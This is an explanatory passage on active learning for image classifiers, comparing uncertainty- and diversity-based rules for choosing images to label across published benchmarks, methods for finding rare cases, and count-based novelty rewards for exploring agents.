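Here p is the list of class probabilities, ŷ has a 1 for the top answer and 0 for the others, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other. g(x) is close to zero when the top answer's probability is near 1, because p then almost equals ŷ, and it is large when that probability is low. BADGE draws images one at a time, with probability proportional to the squared distance between g(x) and the nearest g already in the batch. Two images that produce the same kind of uncertainty are therefore unlikely to enter the batch together.

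### Five photographs and two labels

Suppose a network has to tell mugs from bowls and jugs. Its labelled photographs are all ordinary side views, with features at (0, 0), and there is money to label two of these five:

| Photograph | Mug / bowl / jug | Entropy (bits) | Margin | Features | Distance to nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mug from the side | 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.97 | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
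| B: mug from below | 0.40 / 0.35 / 0.25 | 1.56 | 0.05 | (3, 4) | 5.0 |
| C: the next video frame after B | 0.41 / 0.34 / 0.25 | 1.56 | 0.07 | (3, 3.9) | 4.9 |
| D: mug half under a cloth | 0.50 / 0.48 / 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.02 | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| E: mug shaped like an owl | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.92 | (8, 0) | 8.0 |

Ranking by entropy selects B and C, so the second label adds almost nothing. Ranking by margin selects D and B. Greedy k-center selection takes E first, because it is 8.0 from the nearest labelled image, and then B, which is still 5.0 from its nearest labelled image.

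Neither uncertainty score would select E, because the network misclassifies the owl as a jug with high confidence. The diversity rule does select E, but only because the picture is unlike the others, so it would also select a blurred photograph of a thumb.

If BADGE starts with B, which has the largest g, its chance of drawing the near-copy C next is about 1 in 2,000. It draws E with 46% probability, A with 41% and D with 13%. A and E both have a g close to zero, so once one of them is in the batch, the other is unlikely to follow, and the third draw selects D more than 90% of the time. BADGE therefore selects few images that the network is already sure about, even when there are many of them.

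### How much of the gain survives better training?

Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019), in *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, tested several rules for choosing which images to label on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They began with 5,000 randomly chosen labeled images and added 2,500 per round until they had 20,000. With plain training, every rule beat random selection on CIFAR-10, the best by 3.2 percentage points.

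They then repeated the experiment with data augmentation, training the network on flipped, cropped or otherwise altered copies of each image. Accuracy rose sharply for every method, and the selection rules ended up within 0.4 points of one another. On CIFAR-100, where the best rule had beaten random selection by 1.4 points without augmentation, some rules now did worse than random.

Mittal and colleagues also pointed out that active learning usually trains the network only on the labelled images, which wastes the rest. *Semi-supervised learning* uses both, for instance by training the network to give the same answer for an unlabelled image and an altered copy of it. With 5,000 randomly chosen labels, semi-supervised learning nearly matched the selection rules' earlier results with 20,000. Adding a selection rule to semi-supervised learning gained at most 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100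 the same rule struggled to match random selection. When the team started with only 250 or 500 labels, no rule consistently beat random selection.

Mittal and colleagues tested selection on a task where each label takes a lot of work, since choosing well might matter more there. People had to outline every object, which took an estimated 33 mouse clicks per image. Selecting images by entropy scored 1.1 points higher than selecting at random, but random selection did best once they added semi-supervised training.

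Each of these results comes from only a few runs, and the two CIFAR datasets have the same number of images in every class, unlike most real photo collections. Lüth and colleagues list testing on too few kinds of dataset as one of five pitfalls in the field. The others are trying only one size of starting set, trying only one batch size, tuning the network badly, and leaving out alternatives such as semi-supervised learning.

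Bad tuning alone can make choosing which images to label appear to beat choosing them at random. By adjusting three training settings, Lüth and colleagues reached about 44% accuracy with 200 labels, a result that took 1,000 labels in an earlier study. Their random baseline also beat the published scores of several recent selection methods on the CIFAR datasets.

The pitfalls matter because of the "validation paradox". Someone with a new set of photographs can't try five selection rules and keep the best one, because each trial uses up labels that the rule was meant to save. They have to choose a rule in advance, based on evidence from other datasets.

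Lüth and colleagues developed their procedure on three versions of CIFAR, then ran it on two datasets they had not used in development, one of skin lesions and one of traffic images. They compared four rules for choosing images with random selection at three budget levels. BADGE never did worse than random selection. Entropy and another uncertainty rule sometimes did on the traffic images, which could not have been predicted from the development data. Selection helped most on datasets where some classes were much rarer than others.

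In Lüth and colleagues' experiments, semi-supervised training considerably improved results only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though it had done very well for Mittal and colleagues, and it took about 80 times as long as ordinary training. Lüth and colleagues acknowledge that their small network and short training runs may have limited the improvement. They also tuned each network on a separate labelled set five times as large as the starting set, and a real project would have to pay for those labels too.

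*Deep Active Learning: A Reality Check* (Gashi, Deng and Elezi, 2024) found larger gains. The study compared five selection rules with random selection on four datasets, adding 1,000 labels per round and averaging five runs. The Caltech datasets contain larger photographs of everyday objects.

| Dataset | Labels | Random (%) | Entropy (%) | Core-Set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 80.9 |
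| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 91.9 | 94.4 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 37.0 | 34.7 | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 | 66.7 | 69.9 | 68.1 |
| Caltech-101 | 5,000 | 62.7 | 70.0 | 66.4 |
| Caltech-256 | 10,000 | 45.7 | 48.0 | 47.1 |

A lead of 2.5 points at the end of training can mean needing far fewer labels. On CIFAR-10, selecting images by entropy beat random selection's final score with 12,000 labels, 40% fewer than the 20,000 used by random selection. On CIFAR-100 it needed 17,000, or 15% fewer. Gashi and colleagues concluded that no newer rule clearly beat entropy, the simplest one. However, they used the same training settings for all four datasets, so better tuning might have narrowed some of these gaps.

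They also found that choosing which images to label still helped after semi-supervised training. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.6% with random selection, 88.9% with entropy, and 90.0% with a rule that picks images whose altered copies get different predictions from the network. This conflicts with what Mittal and colleagues saw at small labeling budgets. The two teams used different semi-supervised methods, and neither study shows which result is more typical.

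Selecting images by entropy did far worse than random selection when the pool contained copies. Gashi and colleagues put five copies of every CIFAR-10 image into the pool. With 5,000 labels, random selection reached 81.0% accuracy and entropy selection only 55.8%, because identical images have identical scores and enter the batch together. When they instead drew 10,000 images at random, few of them copies of each other, and labelled the 1,000 most uncertain, accuracy rose to 82.8%. Selecting frames from video requires a similar safeguard, because one view of a mug can fill 300 nearly identical frames.

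### Typical pictures first, odd ones later

On CIFAR-100, entropy was behind random at 5,000 labels and ahead at 20,000, and the lines crossed at about 9,000. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, offer an explanation. They divide the possible images into an easy region, which makes up a share p of the data, and a hard region, where each label teaches only a fraction α as much. If E(m) is the error that remains in the easy region after m labels, then

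total error = p × E(m₁) + (1 − p) × E(α × m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of labels in the easy and hard regions. In their worked example, p is 0.8, α is 0.1, and error falls exponentially, so that E(m) = e^(−m). The units of m are arbitrary. The benefit of a little more labelling is the rate at which it reduces the total error:

benefit in the easy region = 0.8 × e^(−m₁)

benefit in the hard region = 0.02 × e^(−0.1 × m₂)

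Suppose the labels so far were chosen at random, and 80% of them are in the easy region. When the total m is 1, extra labelling is worth 0.36 in the easy region and 0.02 in the hard one, so typical images are 18 times as valuable as unusual ones. When m is 10, the easy region has almost no error left to remove. Extra labelling is worth 0.0003 there and 0.016 in the hard region, and unusual images are about 60 times as valuable as typical ones. Unusual images become more valuable than typical ones at about m = 4.7.

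The model assumes that the two regions learn separately, so labeling an ordinary mug doesn't help the network recognize a strange one. Real networks share what they learn across regions, which may change where the switch occurs. The order also depends on how common the easy images are. With α at 0.1, the advice reverses if they make up less than about 9% of the data, because labeling them then brings too little improvement.

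Hacohen and colleagues turned the idea into a selection method called TypiClust. It starts by training a network on the unlabelled images to obtain features, with no labels at all. It then sorts the images into clusters, making as many clusters as there will be labelled images after the next batch. From each of the largest clusters without a label, it selects the most typical image, meaning the one with the closest neighbours:

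typicality(x) = 1 / (average distance from x to its 20 nearest neighbours)

TypiClust selected just ten CIFAR-10 images to label. Semi-supervised training on these and the remaining unlabeled images reached 93.2% accuracy, 39.4 percentage points higher than with random selection.

TypiClust beat random selection partly because ten random images miss an average of 3.5 of the ten classes, and a network can't learn the name of a class it has no label for. But TypiClust also beat random selection with an equal number of images per class. Accuracy was lower when the team picked a random image from each cluster instead of the most typical one. It was also lower when they skipped clustering and picked the most typical images overall, since those tend to look alike.

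Images near the border between two classes were bad early examples even when uncertainty was measured well. Hacohen and colleagues tested whether uncertainty rules fail at low budgets because a network trained on only ten labels gives unreliable estimates of its own uncertainty. They trained another network on the whole labelled dataset and used its much more reliable margins to choose images for a new network. The new network did even worse than with the ordinary uncertainty rules. The ordinary rules may have done less damage because their early scores were so noisy that their choices were closer to random.

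In practice, it is hard to know when a budget stops being low. Hacohen and colleagues leave that open, and the point varies. Gashi and colleagues found that selecting by entropy already beat random selection on CIFAR-10 at 2,000 labels, well before it caught up on CIFAR-100. Lüth and colleagues saw few early failures once they had tuned their networks, except with entropy.

### Starting from a pretrained network

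Most developers now build an image recogniser by taking a network that has already learned general features from a huge collection of images and training a small classifier on top. Nguyen, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning*, tested selection in this setting with DINOv2, the network that had coped best with altered pictures. They trained only the final classifier and averaged the results of five runs. Their datasets included Food101, which contains photographs of dishes, and DomainNet-Real, which contains varied everyday photographs. One of the selection rules they tested, ProbCover, tries to cover the densely populated parts of the data and avoid outliers.

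| Dataset and round | Random (%) | Entropy (%) | Margin (%) | Core-Set (%) | BADGE (%) | ProbCover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, round 4 | 78.7 | 67.0 | 82.6 | 77.9 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100, round 20 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.2 | 88.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |
| Food101, round 4 | 77.0 | 58.6 | 75.4 | 62.8 | 76.2 | 82.0 |
| Food101, round 20 | 88.2 | 84.5 | 90.0 | 82.8 | 90.2 | 88.7 |
| DomainNet-Real, round 4 | 73.0 | 58.6 | 72.9 | 69.1 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
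| DomainNet-Real, round 20 | 82.8 | 80.9 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 79.7 |

Using a pretrained network made far more difference than the selection rule. On CIFAR-100, the pretrained network reached 89.8% accuracy with about 2,000 labeled images chosen at random, while the networks that Gashi and colleagues trained from scratch reached only 66.7% with 20,000.

Even with pretraining, entropy trailed random selection on all three datasets, by up to 18 points in round 4 and up to 4 points in round 20. Core-Set also stayed below random throughout, although it was ahead of entropy in round 4. BADGE finished 1.5 to 2.2 points ahead of random, although in round 4 it was slightly behind on Food101, within the variation between runs. Margin did almost as well as BADGE by the end, and it is an uncertainty rule like entropy, so entropy's poor results don't rule out choosing images by uncertainty. Entropy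 is highest when the network spreads its probability across many classes, while a small margin requires only that the top two classes be close. Labels that help the network tell those two apart may be more useful.

ProbCover fits the budget theory fairly well. Early on, it led these rules on two of the three datasets, but it ended below random selection on two of the three. Nguyen and colleagues' own method combines uncertainty, disagreement with a second pretrained network, and a final step that spreads the batch out. The method beat BADGE by 0.3 to 0.6 points in round 20. Removing the spreading step on CIFAR-100 lowered average accuracy over all rounds by about 5 points.

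A pretrained network can also choose the first batch, before the new classifier exists. Mirzaee, Fallah Estalkhzir and Mohammadi (2026), in *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models*, used a pretrained detector's features to pick 50 aerial photographs with varied contents, then trained a new detector on them to find objects such as ships and vehicles. It scored 43.8 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 37.2 after a random first batch. Both versions then used the same uncertainty rule to add images. Four rounds later the scores were almost equal, at 56.9 and 56.4, and individual runs varied by much more than that difference.

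### When selection matches or loses to random

Choosing what to label matters to ecologists because their camera traps and sound recorders produce far more data than experts can label. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, reviewed 164 studies. In the seven that reported a label saving alongside a random baseline, savings averaged 64%, with a maximum of 89%.

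These savings are much larger than the 15% and 40% on the CIFAR collections, but McEwen and colleagues warn that such figures can be misleading. A camera trap may take thousands of nearly identical pictures of the same patch of grass, so a small random sample would also have been enough for good accuracy. The saving also depends on the target accuracy researchers choose. In addition, the random baseline's reported performance varies by as much as 13% between studies that use the same dataset and settings. This is several times the usual gain from selection, so beating a single random run is weak evidence that selection helps.

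The review lists three conditions in which selection can match or fall below random:

- The network has too few labels to produce useful scores, which researchers call a cold start.
- The batches are large, so they fill up with similar images before the network can learn from any of them.
- The images differ from those the network learned from, for example because they come from a new site.

In one study in the review, which compared seven rules on long environmental recordings, margin was the only rule that never beat the baseline. Margin did well with DINOv2, and the contrast illustrates the validation paradox. In another study, a pure diversity rule saved no labels. According to McEwen and colleagues, the rules that failed used a single criterion, and the largest gains came from rules that combined uncertainty with diversity.

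Smaller batches don't reliably help. In Lüth and colleagues' experiments, they raised one failing uncertainty rule to the level of random selection on CIFAR-100 but made little difference to the other rules. Gashi and colleagues found that entropy-based selection did worse with batches of 500 than with batches of 1,000 (72.8% versus 76.1% at 3,000 labels). They suggest that very small batches contain only the hardest images.

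### A learner that seeks only the unusual

Entropy and Core-Set come about as close as any active learning method to seeking out whatever is confusing or unfamiliar. Both can beat random selection when the network has many labels and the pool is clean, but they waste labels when there are few to spend or the pool contains repeated images. A household robot that rewarded itself only for finding strange images would probably have the same problem. It might record a hundred frames of a half-covered mug before learning what an ordinary mug looks like, or keep photographing reflections in a kettle.

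The experiments suggest that the robot's makers could instead start by labelling a varied set of typical pictures, then move towards those that are difficult for the network, while spreading each batch over different kinds of picture. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2025 method, UHerding, that makes this shift gradually, favouring diversity at low labelling budgets and uncertainty at high ones. Drawing part of each batch at random is a simple safeguard against copies.

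The scores may also be misleading. Mittal and colleagues suspect that selection often loses because the chosen images no longer resemble the test distribution. If so, part of the loss depends on how common each kind of image is in the test. Suppose rare situations make up 1% of a test. A recogniser that used to get all of them wrong and now gets all of them right gains one point of average accuracy. If it also becomes two points worse on everything else, its average falls by about one point, and the selection rule looks like a failure. Somebody whose robot already handles ordinary mugs well enough might still prefer that recogniser, but they couldn't tell from average accuracy that it had improved on rare situations.

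## Does selection find the rare cases in particular?

Selection often picks out the rare cases if the pool contains some and the network's features separate them from everything else. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this. If covered mugs make up 0.1% of a test set, they can change average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the one or two points by which selection rules usually differ.

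### Measures that register a rare case

Per-class recall is the share of a class's test images that the network gets right. Balanced accuracy averages these recalls, so a class with ten images counts as much as one with ten thousand. Recall alone is easy to inflate, since a network that answers "mug" to everything finds every mug. Researchers therefore also report precision, the share of "mug" answers that are correct, and often combine the two:

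F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A network that finds eight of ten covered mugs and raises eight false alarms has a recall of 80%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.62.

Rare cases can also occur within a common class. A recogniser with 99% recall on mugs may still miss every mug seen from below. To detect this, researchers can split the test images into groups, such as mugs from below, and report the accuracy on the worst group, but somebody has to think of the group beforehand. To judge the selection rule separately from the recogniser, researchers count how many rare items the rule finds per item labelled.

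All these measures are noisy when the test contains few rare images. A random test set of 10,000 pictures would include about ten covered mugs. If the true recall is 50%, the recall measured on those ten will typically be off by about 16 points, so a useful test needs many more covered mugs than random sampling provides.

### Searching outward from five pictures

Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, looked for things that appear in as few as one image in 50,000. Their method, SEALS, assumes that pictures of the same rare thing have similar features even if the network never learned its name:

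1. A pretrained network computes features for every image in the pool, and an index stores them so that a computer can look up an image's nearest neighbours quickly.
2. The search starts with five pictures of the concept and 95 random pictures without it. The 100 nearest neighbours of each one become the candidates.
3. A simple classifier trains on the labelled pictures and scores only the candidates. People label the 100 with the best scores.
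4. The neighbours of the newly labelled pictures join the candidates, and the search returns to step 3 until it has used 2,000 labels.

Coleman and colleagues compared this with scoring the whole pool in every round. On the two smaller pools below, they labeled whatever the classifier rated most likely to show the concept.

| Pool | Images | Share scored | Rare images found | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
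| ImageNet | 639,906 | 6.0% | 74.2% (74.5% when scoring everything) | 12 seconds instead of 43 |
| OpenImages | 6.8 million | 0.8% | 35.1% (35.1% when scoring everything) | 82 seconds instead of 285 |
| Web images | 10 billion | about 0.1% | about 100 times as many as random labelling | seconds per round on one machine instead of minutes on a large cluster |

The neighbour search reduces computation, but the scoring rule accounts for the saving in labels, because it finds about as many rare images when it scans the whole pool without the neighbour search. An average ImageNet concept had about 1,280 pictures in the pool. Labelling 2,000 random pictures would find four of them, while the search found around 950. The times exclude computing the features and building the index, which a company can reuse for many searches.

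The figure for OpenImages is lower partly because its most common "rare" concept had about 6,000 pictures, and 2,000 labels can find at most a third of those. The search also did much better on concepts whose pictures clustered tightly, such as "monster truck" and "blackberry", than on "electric blue" and "meal", whose pictures have less in common.

Finding more of the rare pictures did not produce better classifiers. On ImageNet, labelling by entropy found 57% of them and produced classifiers with an average precision of 0.695, while the rule that found 74% produced classifiers that scored 0.692. Average precision is 1 when every picture of the concept ranks above every other picture. Labelling at random gave 0.436, and labelling the entire pool gave 0.699. Among the 10 billion web images, the rule that favours likely matches produced poor classifiers, and Coleman and colleagues suspect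 this was because it collected near-copies.

Greedy k-center selection never beat random selection in these experiments. It spreads labels over the whole pool, and a concept that makes up a thousandth of the pool gets few of them. *Less Is More in the Long Tail* (2026) states more generally that covering the feature space does not guarantee balanced labels when the pool is long-tailed.

The five starting pictures are hard to find. If one image in a million shows the rare case, somebody would have to look through about five million random images to find five. They could instead type a description into an image search, and *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) measured how well that works. Over eight months, labellers marked 90 rare categories, such as wheelchairs and people on crutches, in 423,798 driving images, spending more than a minute on each image. If a category has 100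 pictures, the first 100 results of the best text search would contain about 18 of them, going by the average over all categories. Typical errors were returning ambulances for medical staff and dirty windscreens for fog.

Eighteen hits are enough to start a neighbour search, but the search may then work poorly. Ranking the images by their similarity to five examples scored 8.3% in average precision, compared with 14.3% for text. The rare object in a street scene is often tiny, with a median size below 28 by 28 pixels for one group of categories, so the nearest neighbours of a wheelchair picture may show similar streets rather than other wheelchairs. ImageNet photographs usually centre on their subject, but a mug in the corner of a kitchen frame is closer to the driving case, so 74% would be an optimistic forecast for the mug.

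### Rare vehicles and difficult ones

Self-driving car companies also need examples of unusual objects within common classes. A flatbed trailer is a vehicle, but it looks little like a saloon car, and no label marks it as rare. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), a study from the robotaxi company Waymo, estimated rarity from the features of the detector, the network that draws boxes around vehicles in laser scans.

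They first trained the detector on a fully labelled tenth of the data. For each vehicle that it then detected, they took its features and compressed them to ten numbers, x. A second network, called a normalising flow, learned a reversible transformation that turns the cloud of all such points into a standard bell-shaped cloud. Because the density of a bell-shaped cloud is known at every point, undoing the transformation gives the density at x:

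log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

Here z is the transformed point, and the last term corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around x. The rarity score is −log p(x). A vehicle scores 4.6 points higher than another if the density at its point is 100 times lower.

Uncertainty would be a simpler score, but it mixes rare objects with hard ones. A network may be uncertain about a trailer because it has seen few trailers, and more examples can fix that. It may also be uncertain about a car 80 metres away that returned only four laser points, and similar examples won't supply the missing information. To test the distinction, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues trained five copies of the detector from different starting points and measured uncertainty by how much their scores disagreed. They then discarded any object more than 50 metres away or with fewer than 200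 laser points.

Each method chose 1,268 objects for people to label. Vehicles longer than seven metres served as a check on whether the methods found rare cases, because these vehicles are rare and easy to count.

| How the objects were chosen | Large vehicles among 1,268 |
|---|---|
| At random | 33 |
| Disagreement between five detectors | 174 |
| Disagreement, after removing hard objects | 312 |
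| Rarity score | 388 |
| Rarity score, after removing hard objects | 404 |

Removing the hard objects nearly doubled the yield of the uncertainty method. For pedestrians, who return fewer laser points than trucks, the team had to lower the filter's threshold from 200 points to 10. The filter also needs care outside driving, because one that discards partly hidden objects would throw away a mug under a dishcloth, which is rare but easy for people to recognise.

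People label by *track*, meaning one object followed through a whole 20-second scene. A person checks that the highest-scoring detection is a real object, labels it in every frame it appears in, and removes its other detections from the queue. This suits labelling tools, which in effect charge by the track, and keeps one trailer from filling the batch with near-copies. A stronger detector, which uses five frames at a time, labels the objects that people skipped.

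The extra tracks were about 3% of those in the unlabelled data. They raised average precision on large vehicles from 43.6 to 57.1, compared with 60.2 for a detector trained with full labelling. Automatic labels had already matched full labelling on ordinary vehicles, leaving little to gain there. With 6% of the tracks, the detector matched full labelling on both kinds of vehicle, although full labelling kept a small lead on large vehicles under a stricter test of how closely the boxes fit.

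The rise from 43.6 to 57.1 overstates what selection contributed, since the comparison detector had no extra human labels. A smaller experiment with pedestrians gave random selection the same number of labels as selection by rarity. Selecting by rarity raised the overall score from 70.5 to 72.9, and the score on the rarest 5% of pedestrians from 3.8 to 6.0. Even labelling the whole pool brought the score on that group to only 11.1, so much of the problem remains unsolved. The group was also defined by the same rarity score used for selection, which favours the method.

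### Birds on the wrong background

A network can classify images correctly by relying on the wrong feature. If 95% of the waterbirds in its training set appear over water, recognising water works almost as well as recognising the bird. The few pictures of landbirds over water or waterbirds over land expose this shortcut. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network's uncertainty could be used to find these pictures when nobody had marked them.

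The least-confidence rule picks images to label by finding those where the network's top answer has the lowest probability. With a pretrained network, it picked pictures of birds on the wrong background far more often than chance. On a test where half the birds were on the wrong background, average accuracy was 11 points higher than with random selection, mostly because accuracy on the two mismatched groups was an average of 25 points higher. The network needed a fifth of the labels to reach the final accuracy achieved with random selection.

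A likely reason is that a pretrained network already represents both birds and backgrounds. When the two suggest different answers, neither answer gets a high probability, so the picture goes to a labeller. Networks without pretraining gained nothing from selection and sometimes did worse with it. Tamkin and colleagues also found that selection's advantage shrank as they made mismatched pictures more common, as expected if the rule works by finding them.

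Their direct test of the mechanism is less convincing. A simple classifier that used the network's features to identify both bird and background was right 40% of the time with pretraining and 31% without. Guessing among the four combinations would be right 25% of the time. The pretrained features did better, but they are far from cleanly separating bird from background. *Plex* (2022) supports the broader finding with different networks. With pretraining, margin selection matched random selection's best accuracy using 20% to 30% fewer labels.

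Other datasets showed smaller benefits. Selection gained two points on photographs where trees and buildings misleadingly predicted whether a person was present. It gained nine points on wildlife camera pictures, but did no better than random choice when the network had been pretrained on a smaller collection. On tissue samples and satellite images, selection matched random choice or did worse even with pretraining, perhaps because these images differ so much from the photographs the network had trained on.

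### Recent tests on long-tailed pools

Studies from 2026 vary the composition of the pool more systematically. In *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift*, Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville (2026) worked on factory inspection, where almost every image shows a product without defects. They cut photographs of potato leaves and steel sheets into patches, then built pools of 4,300 patches, setting the share that were diseased or faulty between 5% and 100%. They ran each experiment 15 times.

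When 5% of the patches had defects, selecting by entropy or with Core-Set nearly tripled the F1 score for defects. On the potato leaves, selecting by entropy found about three quarters of the faulty patches after people had labelled a fifth of the pool. Random selection would have found about a fifth of them. When every patch had a defect, the advantage on the leaves fell to 0.01 or 0.02. A score averaged over sound and faulty areas barely differed between methods, because the easy background dominated it.

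Core-Set's success here seems to contradict its failure in the search for rare concepts. One difference is that the rare cases here, at 5%, are at least 25 times as common as the concepts in that study. Another may be that a diseased patch stands out from healthy leaves, while a harbour seal is only one of hundreds of things that differ from everything else. The results on potato and steel patches also didn't fully generalise. When Combes and colleagues shrank whole leaf photographs instead of cutting them up, selection helped early on but had no advantage by the end. GALAXY, a rule designed for unbalanced pools, did worse than random selection in half of the settings.

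In *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller benefit on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10. Their method, PriorAL, uses CLIP to guess every image's label, then multiplies CLIP's class probabilities by those of the small network being trained and rescales the products to add up to one. If the combined prediction is confident, the image keeps CLIP's guess as a pseudo-label. People label images from the rest. The table gives balanced accuracy on new images after people had labelled 20% of the pool.

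| Method | Long-tailed CIFAR-10 (%) | Long-tailed medical images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.0 | 49.1 |
| BADGE | 32.5 | 59.6 |
| Core-Set | 32.6 | 55.6 |
| CLIP's guesses, no human labels | 43.1 | 16.1 |
| PriorAL | 41.5 | 57.9 |

On everyday photographs, training on labels guessed by CLIP worked better than every method of choosing which images to label, including the one that used CLIP. On medical images, CLIP's guesses were nearly useless, and choosing images well improved results by up to ten points. For a household robot that needs to tell mugs from jugs, a large pretrained model may therefore be a better starting point than a clever selection rule.

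Zhang and colleagues also corrupted 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels and measured recall on the three rarest classes. BADGE reached 6.9%, CLIP's guesses 16.6% and PriorAL 26.5%. PriorAL did best, but even its network missed nearly three quarters of the rare images.

PriorAL lowers the uncertainty score of images that CLIP assigns to rare classes, so more of them enter training with CLIP's label and fewer go to human labellers. *Active Learning via Vision-Language Model Adaptation with Open Data* (2025) proposes the opposite rule, Tail First Sampling, which takes the images that the model assigns to the most under-represented class and sends the most uncertain of them to labellers. Some will not belong to that class, but the paper conjectures that these are also useful, as hard examples for the model. Which approach is better probably depends on how accurately the model identifies rare classes.

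Selection can work very well when the rare class is easy to describe. In the 2026 study *Active Learning for Planet Habitability Classification under Extreme Class Imbalance*, margin selection reached an early recall of 92.5% on potentially habitable planets, compared with 45.9% for random selection. Temperature and a few related measurements largely determine whether a planet is classed as potentially habitable, which makes the task far simpler than recognising a half-covered mug from pixels.

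### Mistakes that never reach a labeller

Selection rules based on uncertainty miss examples that the network gets wrong with confidence, as they did with the owl-shaped mug. *Deep Active Learning over the Long Tail* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows this with 200 points in three clusters. (The "long tail" here is the late stage of labelling, when gains come slowly.) The middle cluster belongs to one class and the two outer clusters to the other. The network starts with one labelled point from each class, so one outer cluster has no label. Uncertainty selection keeps choosing points near the boundary the network has already drawn, and after 30 labels the network's classification is still badly wrong. Repeatedly choosing the point farthest from all the labelled ones gets the classification almost right with six labels.

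Selecting by distance works in that example because there are only three clusters. In a pool of millions, it has the same trouble with rare concepts that k-center selection had. Waymo's rarity score doesn't depend on the network being uncertain, but it rates only objects that the detector has found, so a trailer that the detector misses never gets a score. Pseudo-labels can make the problem worse by adding confident mistakes to the training data. *Labeled TrustSet Guided* (2026) warns that networks trained on long-tailed data may be overconfident, so it relies on images with true labels instead of pseudo-labels.

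A separate model can flag scenes that the network being trained overlooks. For *nuReasoning* (2026), a driving dataset, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated clips from 1 to 10 for rarity and danger, with high scores reserved for unusual events that change how the car has to drive. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes how Waymo used hand-written rules and multimodal language models to search logs of millions of miles for scenes such as furniture or animals in the road. These systems can catch a scene that the driving network misreads with high confidence, but they look for what is unusual in general, which may not be what that network lacks.

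Labelling a random share of each batch also reveals some confident mistakes. A sample of 1,000 random labels has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any error that affects 0.3% of the pool or more. It will almost certainly miss an error that affects one image in a million.

None of these methods can select an image that isn't in the pool, a limitation Tamkin and colleagues note for their own method. The pool depends on earlier decisions about where to point the camera and which images to keep. Factories short of storage often keep only images of faults. When Combes and colleagues trained on pools like that and tested on patches of which 95% were sound, F1 fell to 0.40 on potato leaves and 0.14 on steel, whichever rule chose the images to label. Those pools lacked ordinary images, whereas the robot's pool is more likely to lack images of the mug's underside.

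## How does an agent seek out situations it has not seen?

The robot has to make a series of movements to get beneath the cupboard before it can photograph the mug's underside. An agent that moves at random seldom completes such a series. A novelty reward helps by rewarding the agent for each unfamiliar situation it reaches along the way. Some ways of measuring unfamiliarity can leave an agent stuck in front of anything unpredictable, such as a television showing static.

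### Twenty right choices in a row

Suppose a corridor has 20 positions with two possible actions at each. One action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, and the agent doesn't know in advance which is which. If it picks at random, it gets all 20 right with probability

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

so it needs about a million tries on average. Most tries end after a step or two, and the total comes to about 2.1 million steps.

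An agent that remembers what it has tried does far better than random choice. There are 20 × 2 = 40 pairs of position and action. To test an untried pair, the agent walks to that position using actions it already knows to be right and then takes the untried one. This takes at most 20 steps, so testing every pair takes at most 40 × 20 = 800 steps. Even if the agent guesses wrong first at every position, it needs only 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps to find all the wrong actions, then 20 more to walk to the end. With 30 positions, random choice would need about a billion tries, while the 800-step limit would rise only to 1,800 steps.

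This calculation assumes that the corridor is deterministic, meaning that the same action at the same position always has the same result. One trial then settles what an action does. If right actions failed 5% of the time, the agent would complete a known route of 20 steps only 36% of the time, and one failure wouldn't prove that an action was wrong. Jiang cites a theoretical minimum for the general case, in which the number of episodes an agent needs grows at least in proportion to

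S × A × H² / ε²

where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode, and ε how far the policy may fall short of the best one. That is more demanding than the corridor, but it still grows much more slowly than a number that doubles with every extra step.

The calculation also assumes that the agent can recognise a position when it returns and remember what it did there. This is easy if the positions are numbered, but a robot's camera almost never records exactly the same image twice.

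### Four measures of unfamiliarity

The corridor agent's record is a set of visit counts. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a standard reward based on them:

novelty reward = β / √N(s, a)

Here N(s, a) counts how often the agent has already tried action a in situation s, and β sets the weight of novelty relative to any other reward. When the agent has taken the action four times, the reward is half what it was after the first time, and after 100 times it is a tenth. The agent learns to maximise its expected total reward over many steps, so it will walk through 15 familiar positions to reach an untried action at the sixteenth.

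With camera images, nearly every count would be zero. Bellemare and colleagues therefore used a density model, which estimates how probable an image is given the images so far. If the model gives an image probability ρ before training on it and ρ′ afterwards, then

pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If training on the image once raises its probability from 1% to 2%, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 1.1%, the pseudo-count is about 10, because the model had little left to learn from the image. A new image that resembles many earlier ones therefore counts as partly familiar.

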